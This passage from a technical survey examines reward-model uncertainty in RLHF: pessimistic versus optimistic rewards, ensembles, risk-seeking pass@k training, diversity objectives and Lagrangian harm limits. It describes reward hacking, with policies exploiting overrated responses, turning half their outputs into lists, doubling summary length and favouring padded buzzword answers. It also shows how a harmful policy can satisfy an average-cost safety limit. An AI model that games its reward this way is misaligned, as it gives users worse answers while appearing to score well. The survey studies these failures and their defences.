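Suppose ten familiar responses are truly worth 5 and ten unusual ones are truly worth 4. The reward model's errors are independent and normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 0.5 for the familiar responses and 2 for the unusual ones. On average, the best-scoring familiar response gets 5.8 and the best-scoring unusual one gets 7.1, so the unusual response usually scores higher although it is worse. With a β of 1, optimism widens the gap to 5.9 against 9.1, while pessimism reverses it to 5.6 against 5.1. Selecting the highest score favours responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, which are mostly unusual ones, and optimism makes this bias worse by adding a larger bonus to the unusual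 responses.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, simulated a similar case with three options, where the worst option had the noisiest score. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and optimized a policy on each. Policies that ignored the noise did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for policies that took the variance into account.

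The damage can grow quickly as developers weaken the KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the true reward that a policy loses by training on a flawed score. The loss depends on the exponential of the error divided by β, the penalty's weight. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.25.

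Optimism makes more sense while developers are still collecting data. If they choose a response because it might be very good and then show it to raters, a bad response gets a low label. The next version of the reward model scores it lower and with less uncertainty, which corrects the mistake, though somebody has to see a bad answer first. When developers optimize against a fixed reward model, nothing corrects the mistake, and the policy learns to repeat the overrated response.

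Some exploring agents earn a bonus for situations that a small network predicts badly, because poor predictions are a sign of novelty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses the same kind of prediction error as a penalty, because a fixed reward model's scores are unreliable for novel inputs.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Coste and colleagues produced the early evidence for pessimism. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label pairs of responses. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, sometimes after flipping 25% of them to imitate disagreement between raters. They optimized a policy against the ensemble and checked its responses with the large model.

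In best-of-k with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the average led to overoptimization, while selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

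Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles with shared and separate pretraining. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-k selection with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining to 90%.

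Some errors survived in every ensemble. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all overrated these patterns, so they hardly disagreed. When members agree, the pessimistic formula, the minimum and the variance penalty all give the same result as the average.

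Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't necessarily solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score performs more and more like one trained on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. A large ensemble therefore removes the problem if that average is correct, but the policy keeps any bias the models share.

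The early studies also disagreed about the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior overall. The plain average was usually the best or close to it, although cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with smaller reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) preferred the minimum as simpler and better suited to model uncertainty. Coste and colleagues liked that it has nothing to tune but warned that it can reduce performance. The minimum also depends heavily on one member of the ensemble, so a single model that underrates a good response can give it a low reward.

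Yu and colleagues' penalty can catch some errors that reward models share, because it measures how unfamiliar a response is rather than how much the models disagree. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtracted its prediction error from the reward. They tested this on reasoning problems, choosing among up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512.

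| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty largely prevented the collapse on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that supplied its training prompts. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical response worked best, which suggests the reward model was a poor guide there. This also limits how far the results apply to helpfulness in general, because a typical answer is often correct in mathematics but clichéd in creative tasks such as writing the opening line of a ghost story.

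### Shrinking uncertain scores towards the average

Two recent methods reduce the influence of an uncertain score without always lowering it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, which is designed for group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

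A single overrated response can distort the advantages of the whole group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer gets a reward of 8, and a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords gets 20. The mean reward of the four responses is 9, so the short answer receives an advantage of −0.15 and the long one receives +1.66.

Their reward model predicts quantiles of the score and turns them into conformal intervals, and they convert each interval's width into a noise variance. To estimate how much the responses really differ, they subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards. The remainder is the signal variance, and the new advantage is

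[ signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of the response) ] · (reward − group mean) / √(signal variance)

Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The group's rewards have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, which leaves a signal variance of 18. The padded answer's undeserved advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the good answer's advantage, which was already wrongly negative, goes from −0.15 to −0.22 because the formula still uses the ordinary group mean, which the padded answer has inflated.

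Pan and colleagues tested whether the intervals identify reliable scores. On three datasets, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured the share of variation in the true ratings that the reward model explained. The share was 0.543 on HelpSteer, 0.794 on UltraFeedback and 0.985 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. It was 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 with the best competing methods, and 0.357, 0.563 and 0.850 with a random half of the responses. Almost any sensible uncertainty estimate therefore did better than random selection, and this one did slightly better than the others. Pan and colleagues state in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they tested only the reward model and leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

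Banerjee and colleagues did train policies with their method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization. It replaces the reward with

(reward − weighted average reward) / variance

where the average gives less weight to uncertain rewards. A response 3 points above average with a variance of 4 scores 0.75, while one that is 1 point above average with a variance of 0.5 scores 2. They define risk as the probability that training produces a policy no better than the one it started from. For normally distributed errors and small enough changes to the policy, they prove that measuring those changes by the covariance of the reward errors minimises this risk. The version for language models is an approximation, because the exact one is impractical for long responses.

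To test it, they trained an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a shared language model with 1 billion parameters. Each run used one member as the reward and estimated the variance from the other 19. They used a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, to check whether the policy had improved. The table shows how often the policy had not improved under each of three limits on the KL divergence.

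| Policy and reward | KL up to 0.5 | KL up to 2 | KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain reward | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance penalty | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk-aware | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B, plain reward | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance penalty | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, risk-aware | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |

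The variance penalty, with the multiple set to 0.1, barely improved on the plain reward. Dividing by the variance helped the larger policy greatly and the smaller one modestly. With only five reward models, the risk for the larger policy at the loosest limit rose to 14.5%, compared with 74.0% for the plain reward. In a simulation with known true rewards, however, using a variance estimate from three models gave a risk of 5.2%, compared with 3.4% for ignoring uncertainty.

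This definition of risk measures how often a policy fails to improve, not how much it improves. A method that made every policy slightly better and none excellent would get a perfect result, so the table can't show whether a method preserves unusually good answers.

### Pessimism about helpfulness as well as harm

The case for pessimism about harm also applies to helpfulness, where a supporter of the split attitude might want optimism. Selecting for high scores favours overrated responses whatever the score measures, and most of the evidence for pessimism comes from helpfulness, summaries and reasoning rather than harm. The responses that a helpfulness model is least certain about are also likely to be unfamiliar to a cost model trained on similar data, so a bonus for uncertain helpfulness could push the policy towards responses whose safety scores are least reliable. Overrating a response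 can also do more damage than underrating one, because a user loses little by missing one brilliant opening line, while a policy that has learned to exploit a scoring error does so for everyone.

Pessimism suppresses good answers because they are unusual. Suppose the ghost-story line in the style of a washing-machine manual is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 9, and a routine line certainly deserves a 4. The unusual line has the higher mean, 5.5, but with a β of 1 its pessimistic reward is only 2.7, so the routine line is preferred. The policy then produces fewer unusual lines, raters see fewer of them, and the reward model's estimates for them stay uncertain. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize earlier methods that keep the whole distribution of selected responses close to the original policy, saying these methods block better answers that are only slightly unusual.

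Subtracting a penalty also helps only to the extent that responses with high uncertainty tend to be overrated or poor. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, the variances were random, so high variance didn't indicate a bad option. With 50 options, a variance penalty with a multiple of 1 raised the risk from 16.3% to 29.1%. The penalty moved the policy towards options with precise scores, whether or not they were good.

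The objection is strongest against pessimism that developers never revisit. They can stay pessimistic during each round of training and send the responses with the highest optimistic values to raters between rounds, so that underrated lines can earn higher rewards. They can also penalise only model uncertainty. The lost-sock line splits raters evenly between a 2 and a 9, but with plenty of ratings little model uncertainty remains, so its reward can stay at 5.5. Applying Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula, which accepts any distribution of scores, to that split would cut the reward to 2.7.

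## When training for high-variance answers makes a model more helpful

High variance in quality is useful when someone keeps only the best of several responses. Suppose policy A always writes responses worth 6, while policy B writes responses worth 2 or 9 with equal probability. B's mean is 5.5, so a user who reads a single response does better on average with A. If the user draws four responses and keeps the best, B yields a 2 only when all four are bad, which happens one time in sixteen. The best of four responses from B is worth 8.56 on average, compared with 6 from A.

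B already scores higher with two drafts, at 7.25, and each further draft adds less. When scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51.

Even a weak selector can make B better than A. If it finds the best of B's four drafts with probability q and otherwise picks one at random, B's average is 8.56q + 5.5(1 − q), which beats A once q exceeds about 0.16. But a selector that always picked the worst draft would do worse than chance, averaging 2.44, and a learned score can behave similarly among responses it overrates.

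Selecting the best of many attempts cannot undo an action that an agent has already taken. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. By the same formula, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. If a checker can recognise the solution, the failed attempts use only computing time.

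The argument for high variance therefore applies only to drafts that can still be discarded. A coding agent that tries ten repairs on a copy of a database can discard nine of them, but it can't if it tries them on the live database. If a chat user compares twenty drafts and one is harmful, the user has already read it, so developers would have to screen the drafts before showing them.

### Training for the best of several responses

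*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. *Max@k* is the average of the best score among k responses, and it equals pass@k when every score is 0 or 1. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) justifies training on pass@k on the grounds that people prompt language models several times and look for a response that works.

For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its slope, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, determines how strongly training pushes p up. With k equal to 4, the slope is 2.9 for a problem the policy solves 10% of the time, 0.5 at 50% and 0.004 at 90%. Training on pass@k therefore concentrates on hard problems and gives easy ones almost no weight. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this emphasis can lower pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. All prompts share one set of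 model parameters, and the update that raises average pass@k can point away from the one that raises pass@1.

Training on max@k also requires a way to divide credit among the k responses. The simplest method gives every response the group's best score. *RSPO* (2025), which treats max@k training as a risk-seeking objective, warns that this makes learning inefficient because weak responses get credit for appearing next to a good one. A common fix rewards each response by how much it raises the group's best score. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) extended this idea to subsets of a larger group.

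Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replaced the mean reward with an exponential objective:

(1/η) · log E[ exp(η · r) ]

As η approaches zero, this value becomes the mean reward, and as η grows, it approaches the highest reward the policy can obtain. A negative η would make it risk-averse. Policy A is worth 6 at every η, while Policy B is worth 5.5 when η is close to zero, 6.10 at 0.1 and 8.31 at 1.

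The formula has the same form as the optimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derived, with 1/η in place of β. It averages over the responses that the policy might write, with the scores taken as correct, so it rewards outcome spread, whereas theirs averages over the possible true scores of one response and so rewards model uncertainty.

### One update, step by step

The exponential objective changes only the advantage that GRPO gives each response. For response i, it becomes

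(1/η) · [ exp(η · rᵢ) / (average of exp(η · r) over the group) − 1 ]

Suppose the policy writes four responses with rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Ordinary training subtracts the mean reward, 0.5, from each. The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Jiang and colleagues do.

| Reward | Ordinary advantage | η = 2 | η = 8 | Best with it minus best without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
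| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.57 | +0.35 | +0.40 |

The third response is better than average, so ordinary training reinforces it, but risk-seeking training discourages it because a better response exists. Suppose all four responses start with a probability of 25%, and the update adds each response's advantage to the logarithm of its probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 100%. The best response rises to 39% with ordinary training and 42% with an η of 2. The third response rises to 26% with ordinary training but falls to 23% with an η of 2.

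With an η of 8, the best response reaches a probability of only 35%. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough η always makes the best response more likely, but that beyond some point a larger η slows the improvement.

The last column contains no negative numbers, so the weak drafts lose probability only because the best one gains it. Jiang and colleagues tested Walder and Karkhanis's method and blamed its lack of negative advantages for a rapid loss of variety and poor results. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes a version whose advantages average zero, to make training more stable.

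### Risk-seeking training on mathematics problems

Language models start reinforcement learning already strongly favoring some responses, which can keep ordinary training from finding better ones. Suppose a policy writes a decent response worth 0.6 in 89% of cases, a bad one worth 0 in 10% and an excellent one worth 1 in 1%. A small ordinary update reinforces the decent response so strongly that the excellent one becomes less likely. With an η of 4, the excellent response becomes more likely. Jiang and colleagues showed the same effect with 100 options and a policy that started near an option worth 0.6. The policy stayed there when η was below 4 and found the option worth 1.0 when η was 4 or more.

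They then trained five language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on math problems with known answers, and compared ordinary GRPO with a version that used the exponential advantage with η = 2. Each cell below shows the average pass@1 and pass@32 over six benchmarks, five of which are sets of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
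| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7%, 30.5% | 21.4%, 37.5% | 21.3%, 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9%, 28.7% | 26.6%, 45.3% | 28.6%, 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8%, 38.4% | 27.7%, 48.1% | 30.3%, 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training improved the best of 32 attempts without making single attempts noticeably worse. The gains came mostly from problems that the GRPO model never solved, but the risk-seeking model sometimes failed on problems that the GRPO model always got right. On the 7-billion-parameter model, two other pass@k methods reached a higher pass@32 than risk-seeking training (49.8% and 51.0%), but their pass@1 was slightly below GRPO's.

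With hundreds of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B still did worse after risk-seeking training than before it. Risk-seeking training outperformed GRPO in this setting because it preserved more of what the models could already do.

These results support seeking variance in outcomes when the checker is exact. Jiang and colleagues qualify their claim that pass@k approximates best-of-k with the condition "under a reliable reward model".

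### Does RiskPO contradict this?

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report much the same benefit from a risk-averse objective in *RiskPO*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, giving extra weight to its worst results. Its average pass@1 on six hard mathematics benchmarks was 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the next-best method. It also solved problems that the GRPO model missed in sixteen attempts, which they take as a sign of wider reasoning ability. Some of the margins are small. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, it scored 33.3% to DAPO's 26.6%, a difference of two problems.

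RiskPO groups questions into bundles of five and counts the correct answers in each bundle. It tracks the 20% and 80% quantiles of these scores during training. Below the 20% quantile, each additional correct answer counts 1 + ω times, where ω is a weight that developers choose. Between the two quantiles it counts once, and above the 80% quantile it does not count. The resulting utility function is concave and made of three straight pieces.

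The two methods apply their risk attitudes to different distributions. Jiang and colleagues' method is risk-seeking across responses to a single question, while RiskPO is risk-averse across bundles of questions. A bundle lands in the lower tail mostly because its questions are hard.

The mathematics shows that the two attitudes fit together. When answers are simply right or wrong, the exponential objective for a question with success rate p is

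(1/η) · log( 1 + p · (exp(η) − 1) )

This curve is concave in p. When η is 2, its slope is 1.95 for a question the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.47 for one it solves 90% of the time, so the same gain in solve rate counts about four times as much on the harder question. The objective is therefore risk-averse over questions, even though it is risk-seeking over responses. Pass@k has the same property, and all three methods shift training towards hard questions.

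Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version, which gave extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles. It led for the first 50 training steps but then improved only from 52% to 54% on the MATH benchmark, while the risk-averse version improved from 52% to 56%. The risk-seeking version's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, collapsed. Ren and colleagues conclude that risk-averse objectives are better than risk-seeking ones. But their risk-seeking version rewards the policy for questions it already answers well, which Jiang and colleagues' method does not. Entropy was lowest with ordinary, risk-neutral training in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

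The two attitudes would actually conflict if both applied to drafts of the same ghost-story opening, scored from 0 to 10. Weighting the lower tail would improve the worst drafts, while weighting the upper tail would improve the best ones. RiskPO did not test the choice between them.

### Loss of variety in fiction

An opening line can't be checked against a correct answer, so a reader or a learned score has to choose among the drafts. A reader can easily beat the 16% threshold if the drafts really differ, but training tends to make them alike.

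In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens in OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site, cut each one off at four points and had the model write five continuations from each point. They compared the base model with the versions released after it was trained to imitate example answers, after preference training and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

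The most relevant result for selection is that the five continuations of one opening differed less in style after training. Their variance fell to 0.83 times the base model's after imitation and to about 0.4 times after the two later stages. The changes within stories were similar. For *New Yorker* openings, about 29% of human sentences were neutral, compared with 13% of the base model's and 45% of the fully trained model's. Sentences expressing conflict made up 20%, 47% and 7.5%, respectively. The fully trained model also wrote in almost the same style whichever collection an opening came from.

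The study doesn't show that the lost variety was worth keeping. The base model's style varied about six times as much between stories as human style did, and Li, Zhu and colleagues describe it as unstable. They did not ask readers to judge the stories, and the best of five continuations didn't necessarily get worse when stylistic variance dropped.

Their survey of other research suggests that model-written fiction lacks variety because annotators systematically prefer familiar text. A 2026 study by Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring names, settings and professions in model-written stories to preference data. If that is right, a risk-seeking objective would push the policy towards familiar text, which the reward model scores highest, and would not restore variety in fiction.

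### Best-of-k does not ask for variety

Even with a perfect score, training on the best of several responses places no value on spread itself. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that when there is only one reward function, this objective always has an optimal policy that gives the same response every time. If policy B learned to write its best response, which scores 9, on every attempt, its max@4 would rise from 8.56 to 9. Spread helps while the policy is searching, or when it can't reliably produce its best work. But someone who asks for twenty slogans would be badly served by a policy that repeats one excellent slogan twenty times.

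The paper's alternative starts from uncertainty about which reward function is right. Training draws several responses, samples a reward function, takes the best score under that function and averages over the functions. Suppose 70% of users want an eerie opening line and 30% want a funny one, and the prompt doesn't reveal which. Training on the average reward makes every line eerie. Training on the best of two makes 70% of the lines eerie and 30% funny. With the best of five, the split is 55% to 45%, because five draws are likely to include an eerie line even when a smaller share of lines are eerie.

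Although the training rule takes a maximum, it works more like insurance than gambling, because the policy spreads its lines so that few users get nothing useful. The policy gives no probability to lines that nobody wants. The training rule also uses disagreement among raters, which a single score would average away.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the idea with panels of eight judges who marked mathematics answers, some of them using the wrong answer key. When six, three or one of the judges had the correct key, their method was more accurate than ordinary training and than two pessimistic rules, which scored each answer by the judges' minimum mark or by their average mark minus the standard deviation. The setup put the minimum rule at a disadvantage, because once two judges expect different answers, no response satisfies all eight, so the minimum is always zero and the policy has nothing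 to learn from. Covering several plausible standards may work better for helpfulness than trying to satisfy all of them, but applying the same approach to harm would deliberately produce some responses that are acceptable only under a standard that may be wrong.

### Vector Policy Optimization

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rewards with several components, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. The model writes three answers in a row and can see the earlier ones as it writes the next. The training algorithm then samples many sets of random weights for the components and finds the best answer's score under each. The average of these best scores is the reward for the three answers together.

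In an example with two components, eerie and funny, a model writes two lines, and the reward is the score of the better line, averaged over random weights on the components. If both lines score 6 on each component, the reward is 6. If one line scores 9 for eerie and 2 for funny, and the other has the scores reversed, each scores only 5.5 under equal weights, but the reward for the pair is 7.25. Two copies of the eerie line would get only 5.5, so the pair's higher reward comes from the lines having different strengths.

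The experiments used models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. MuSiQue asks questions that require several documents, Maze requires a route with conflicting goals, EUREQA requires chains of deduction, and ToolRL requires correct calls to software tools. Each cell shows the average best score among 3 responses, then among 30, under the fixed weights that GRPO trained on.

| Task | GRPO | Max@k training | Vector Policy Optimization |
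|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.711, 0.728 | 0.757, 0.802 | 0.742, 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.432, 0.432 | 0.526, 0.577 | 0.512, 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.212, 0.236 | 0.206, 0.237 | 0.213, 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.921, 0.925 | 0.940, 0.954 | 0.897, 0.952 |

GRPO gained almost nothing from 27 extra responses because its responses were nearly identical. Max@k training did better on three of the tasks with 3 responses, and Vector Policy Optimization did better on three of the tasks with 30. On Maze, however, the model scored 0.714 with 30 responses before any of this training, higher than every trained version. Training on Maze improved the results from a few responses but made the best of many responses worse.

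On a separate programming benchmark, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but the new method overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept the lower pass@1 and recommend the method only for systems that search through several answers.

The most telling result for chat models comes from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, where the method matched or did worse than training on a single score. The method used five scores from an existing reward model, but they rose and fell together, so there were few trade-offs for different answers to cover. Developers who want variety in creative writing would need scores on which good responses differ, such as ratings from readers with different tastes.

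### Variety as the goal, with quality as a limit

Another approach is to measure variety directly and add a bonus for it. This is simple, but the size of the bonus is hard to set. Suppose training multiplies the average reward of a group of drafts by a diversity score between 0 and 1. Drafts that average 4 with a diversity of 0.9 earn 3.6, and drafts that average 7 with a diversity of 0.5 earn 3.5, so training favors the worse group. GX-Chen and colleagues raise this objection to diversity bonuses in general. They also object to plain entropy bonuses because the optimal policy under them gives some probability to every response, including terrible ones.

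Bonuses for variety can still work well when training also rewards correctness. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the meanings of the responses in a group and adds a term to each response's advantage for how much it contributes to the group's variety. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this improved even the accuracy of single answers, raising average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8% when added to GRPO and from 51.7% to 53.8% when added to DAPO. In fiction, where there is no correct answer to check against, the same term would favour a cake recipe over a tenth ghost story because the recipe adds more variety.

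In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) maximise entropy on condition that the average reward is at least as high as standard RLHF would achieve. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(λ · r), where r is the response's reward and λ depends on the required average. Unlike the formula for standard RLHF, this one doesn't include the reference policy. Suppose two opening lines both score 8, and the reference policy writes the familiar one nine times as often as the strange one. Standard RLHF keeps that ratio because the scores are equal, while the new method makes the lines equally likely. A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference policy, which gives a ratio between those two.

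They tested both versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-round chat questions, and GPT-4o graded the quality of the responses out of 10. The diversity figure averages how much the words, meanings and sentence structures vary across repeated responses.

| Model and training | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 37.3 | 7.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLHF | 37.0 | 7.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, entropy with quality limit | 38.7 | 7.92 |
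| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLHF | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, entropy with quality limit | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with KL limit as well | 39.7 | 7.31 |

The version without the KL limit gained 1 to 2 points of diversity over RLHF at about the same quality. The last row shows that a quality limit in the theory doesn't guarantee quality in practice.

The limit also applies to the average, so excellent responses can offset bad ones. When Pan, Hong and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, entropy grew on wrong answers too and the reward fell sharply. They fixed this by rewarding entropy only when the answers were correct. Fiction can't be checked for correctness in this way, but a basic standard of quality may be enough. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model further on creative writing, then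 uses reinforcement learning to reward variety across a group of stories while preserving basic quality. A learned score is more trustworthy in this role because it only has to separate competent stories from poor ones, not pick out the most brilliant one.

There is good reason to treat diversity in creative work as its own objective. A risk-seeking objective relies on the reward model's highest scores, where overrated responses collect, and a policy can satisfy it by repeating one high-scoring response. A diversity objective with a minimum score for each response relies on the reward model's scores near that minimum, and it rewards the variety that the user wanted. It needs a measure of variety that matters to readers, and because it leads the policy to unusual responses, it also needs a separate limit on harm.

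The case for risk-seeking training is stronger when answers can be checked exactly and the hard part is finding any solution, as in competition mathematics.

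## Limiting average harm and rare severe harm

High-variance training needs a separate limit on harm. Developers can limit the average harm over all cases or only over the worst ones, and they can add a margin for error in their estimate. The choice between these averages matters most when harm is rare and severe.

### A price on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that several later ones build on. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the safety labels are used to set one, and the cost model learns to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

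Dai and colleagues began with a strict requirement that every response have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit d on the average cost:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as a price on harm. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the policy maximises

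E[ r(x, y) − λ · (c(x, y) − d) ]

while the price changes during training. It rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when the average is below it. Dai and colleagues update it by the rule

log(new λ) = log(λ) + step size · λ · (average cost − d)

and working with the logarithm keeps the price positive.

Suppose a policy can give two answers. The bold one has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and the cautious one has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, β is 1 and the limit is 0.

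| Price on harm, λ | Probability of the bold answer | Average cost | Next change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 1.58 | Up |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.80 | Up |
| 0.525 | 25% | 0 | None |
| 0.8 | 10% | −0.60 | Down |

The penalty weight changes gradually. At a weight of 0.3 and a step size of 0.04, one update raises the weight by about 1%. Training settles at a weight of about 0.525, where the policy gets as much reward as the limit on harm allows.

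Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds, limiting the average harm score to 0 in the first round and −3 in the others. Human raters judged 53.08% of the model's responses harmful before training and 2.45% afterwards, and also found the final model more helpful. The changing penalty on harm doesn't explain all of this improvement, because each round also used new comparisons, and from the second round on, researchers searched for prompts that still made the latest model give harmful answers.

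In a separate comparison, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of a weight adjusted during training, as judged by GPT-4. Once training has settled, a limit on harm corresponds to some fixed weight, so the main advantage of adjusting the weight is that developers don't have to guess it.

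*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update to multimodal models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost during text generation, without changing the model's weights.

### How a harmful policy can pass

In the example above, the policy gives the bold answer, which the cost model scores as unsafe, a quarter of the time. It still meets its limit because three cautious answers at −1 cancel each bold answer at 3. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object to average limits for this reason in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. A policy can even lower its average by making its safe answers score as even safer, without giving up any harmful ones.

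Developers could stop this by counting every harm score below zero as zero, but a limit on the mean would still allow rare severe harm. Suppose policy A's responses always score 1, while 99% of policy B's responses score 0 and the other 1% score 60. B has the lower mean, 0.6, so it meets a limit of 0.8 and A doesn't. Yet the worst 5% of responses average 12 for B (the 1% that score 60 and another 4% that score 0) and 1 for A.

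A limit on the 99% quantile would miss the problem too, because 99% of B's responses cost nothing.

A limit on average harm is risk-neutral about harm. Safe RLHF scores and limits harm separately from helpfulness, but this does not by itself provide the risk aversion about harm that a split attitude requires.

### A safety test on held-out prompts

Even a developer who cares only about the average has to estimate it from a sample, and a policy can pass by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that allows for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

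1. Developers split their prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. They train a candidate model on the training set, under a tighter limit than the one they care about.
3. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores its answers, and the algorithm computes an upper bound on the true average cost.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and developers can collect more data or fall back on an earlier model.

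For m held-out answers, the bound is

average cost + k · (standard deviation of the costs) / √m

The multiplier k comes from Student's t-distribution. For a large sample, k is about 1.28 if developers accept a 10% chance of approving a model that breaks the limit.

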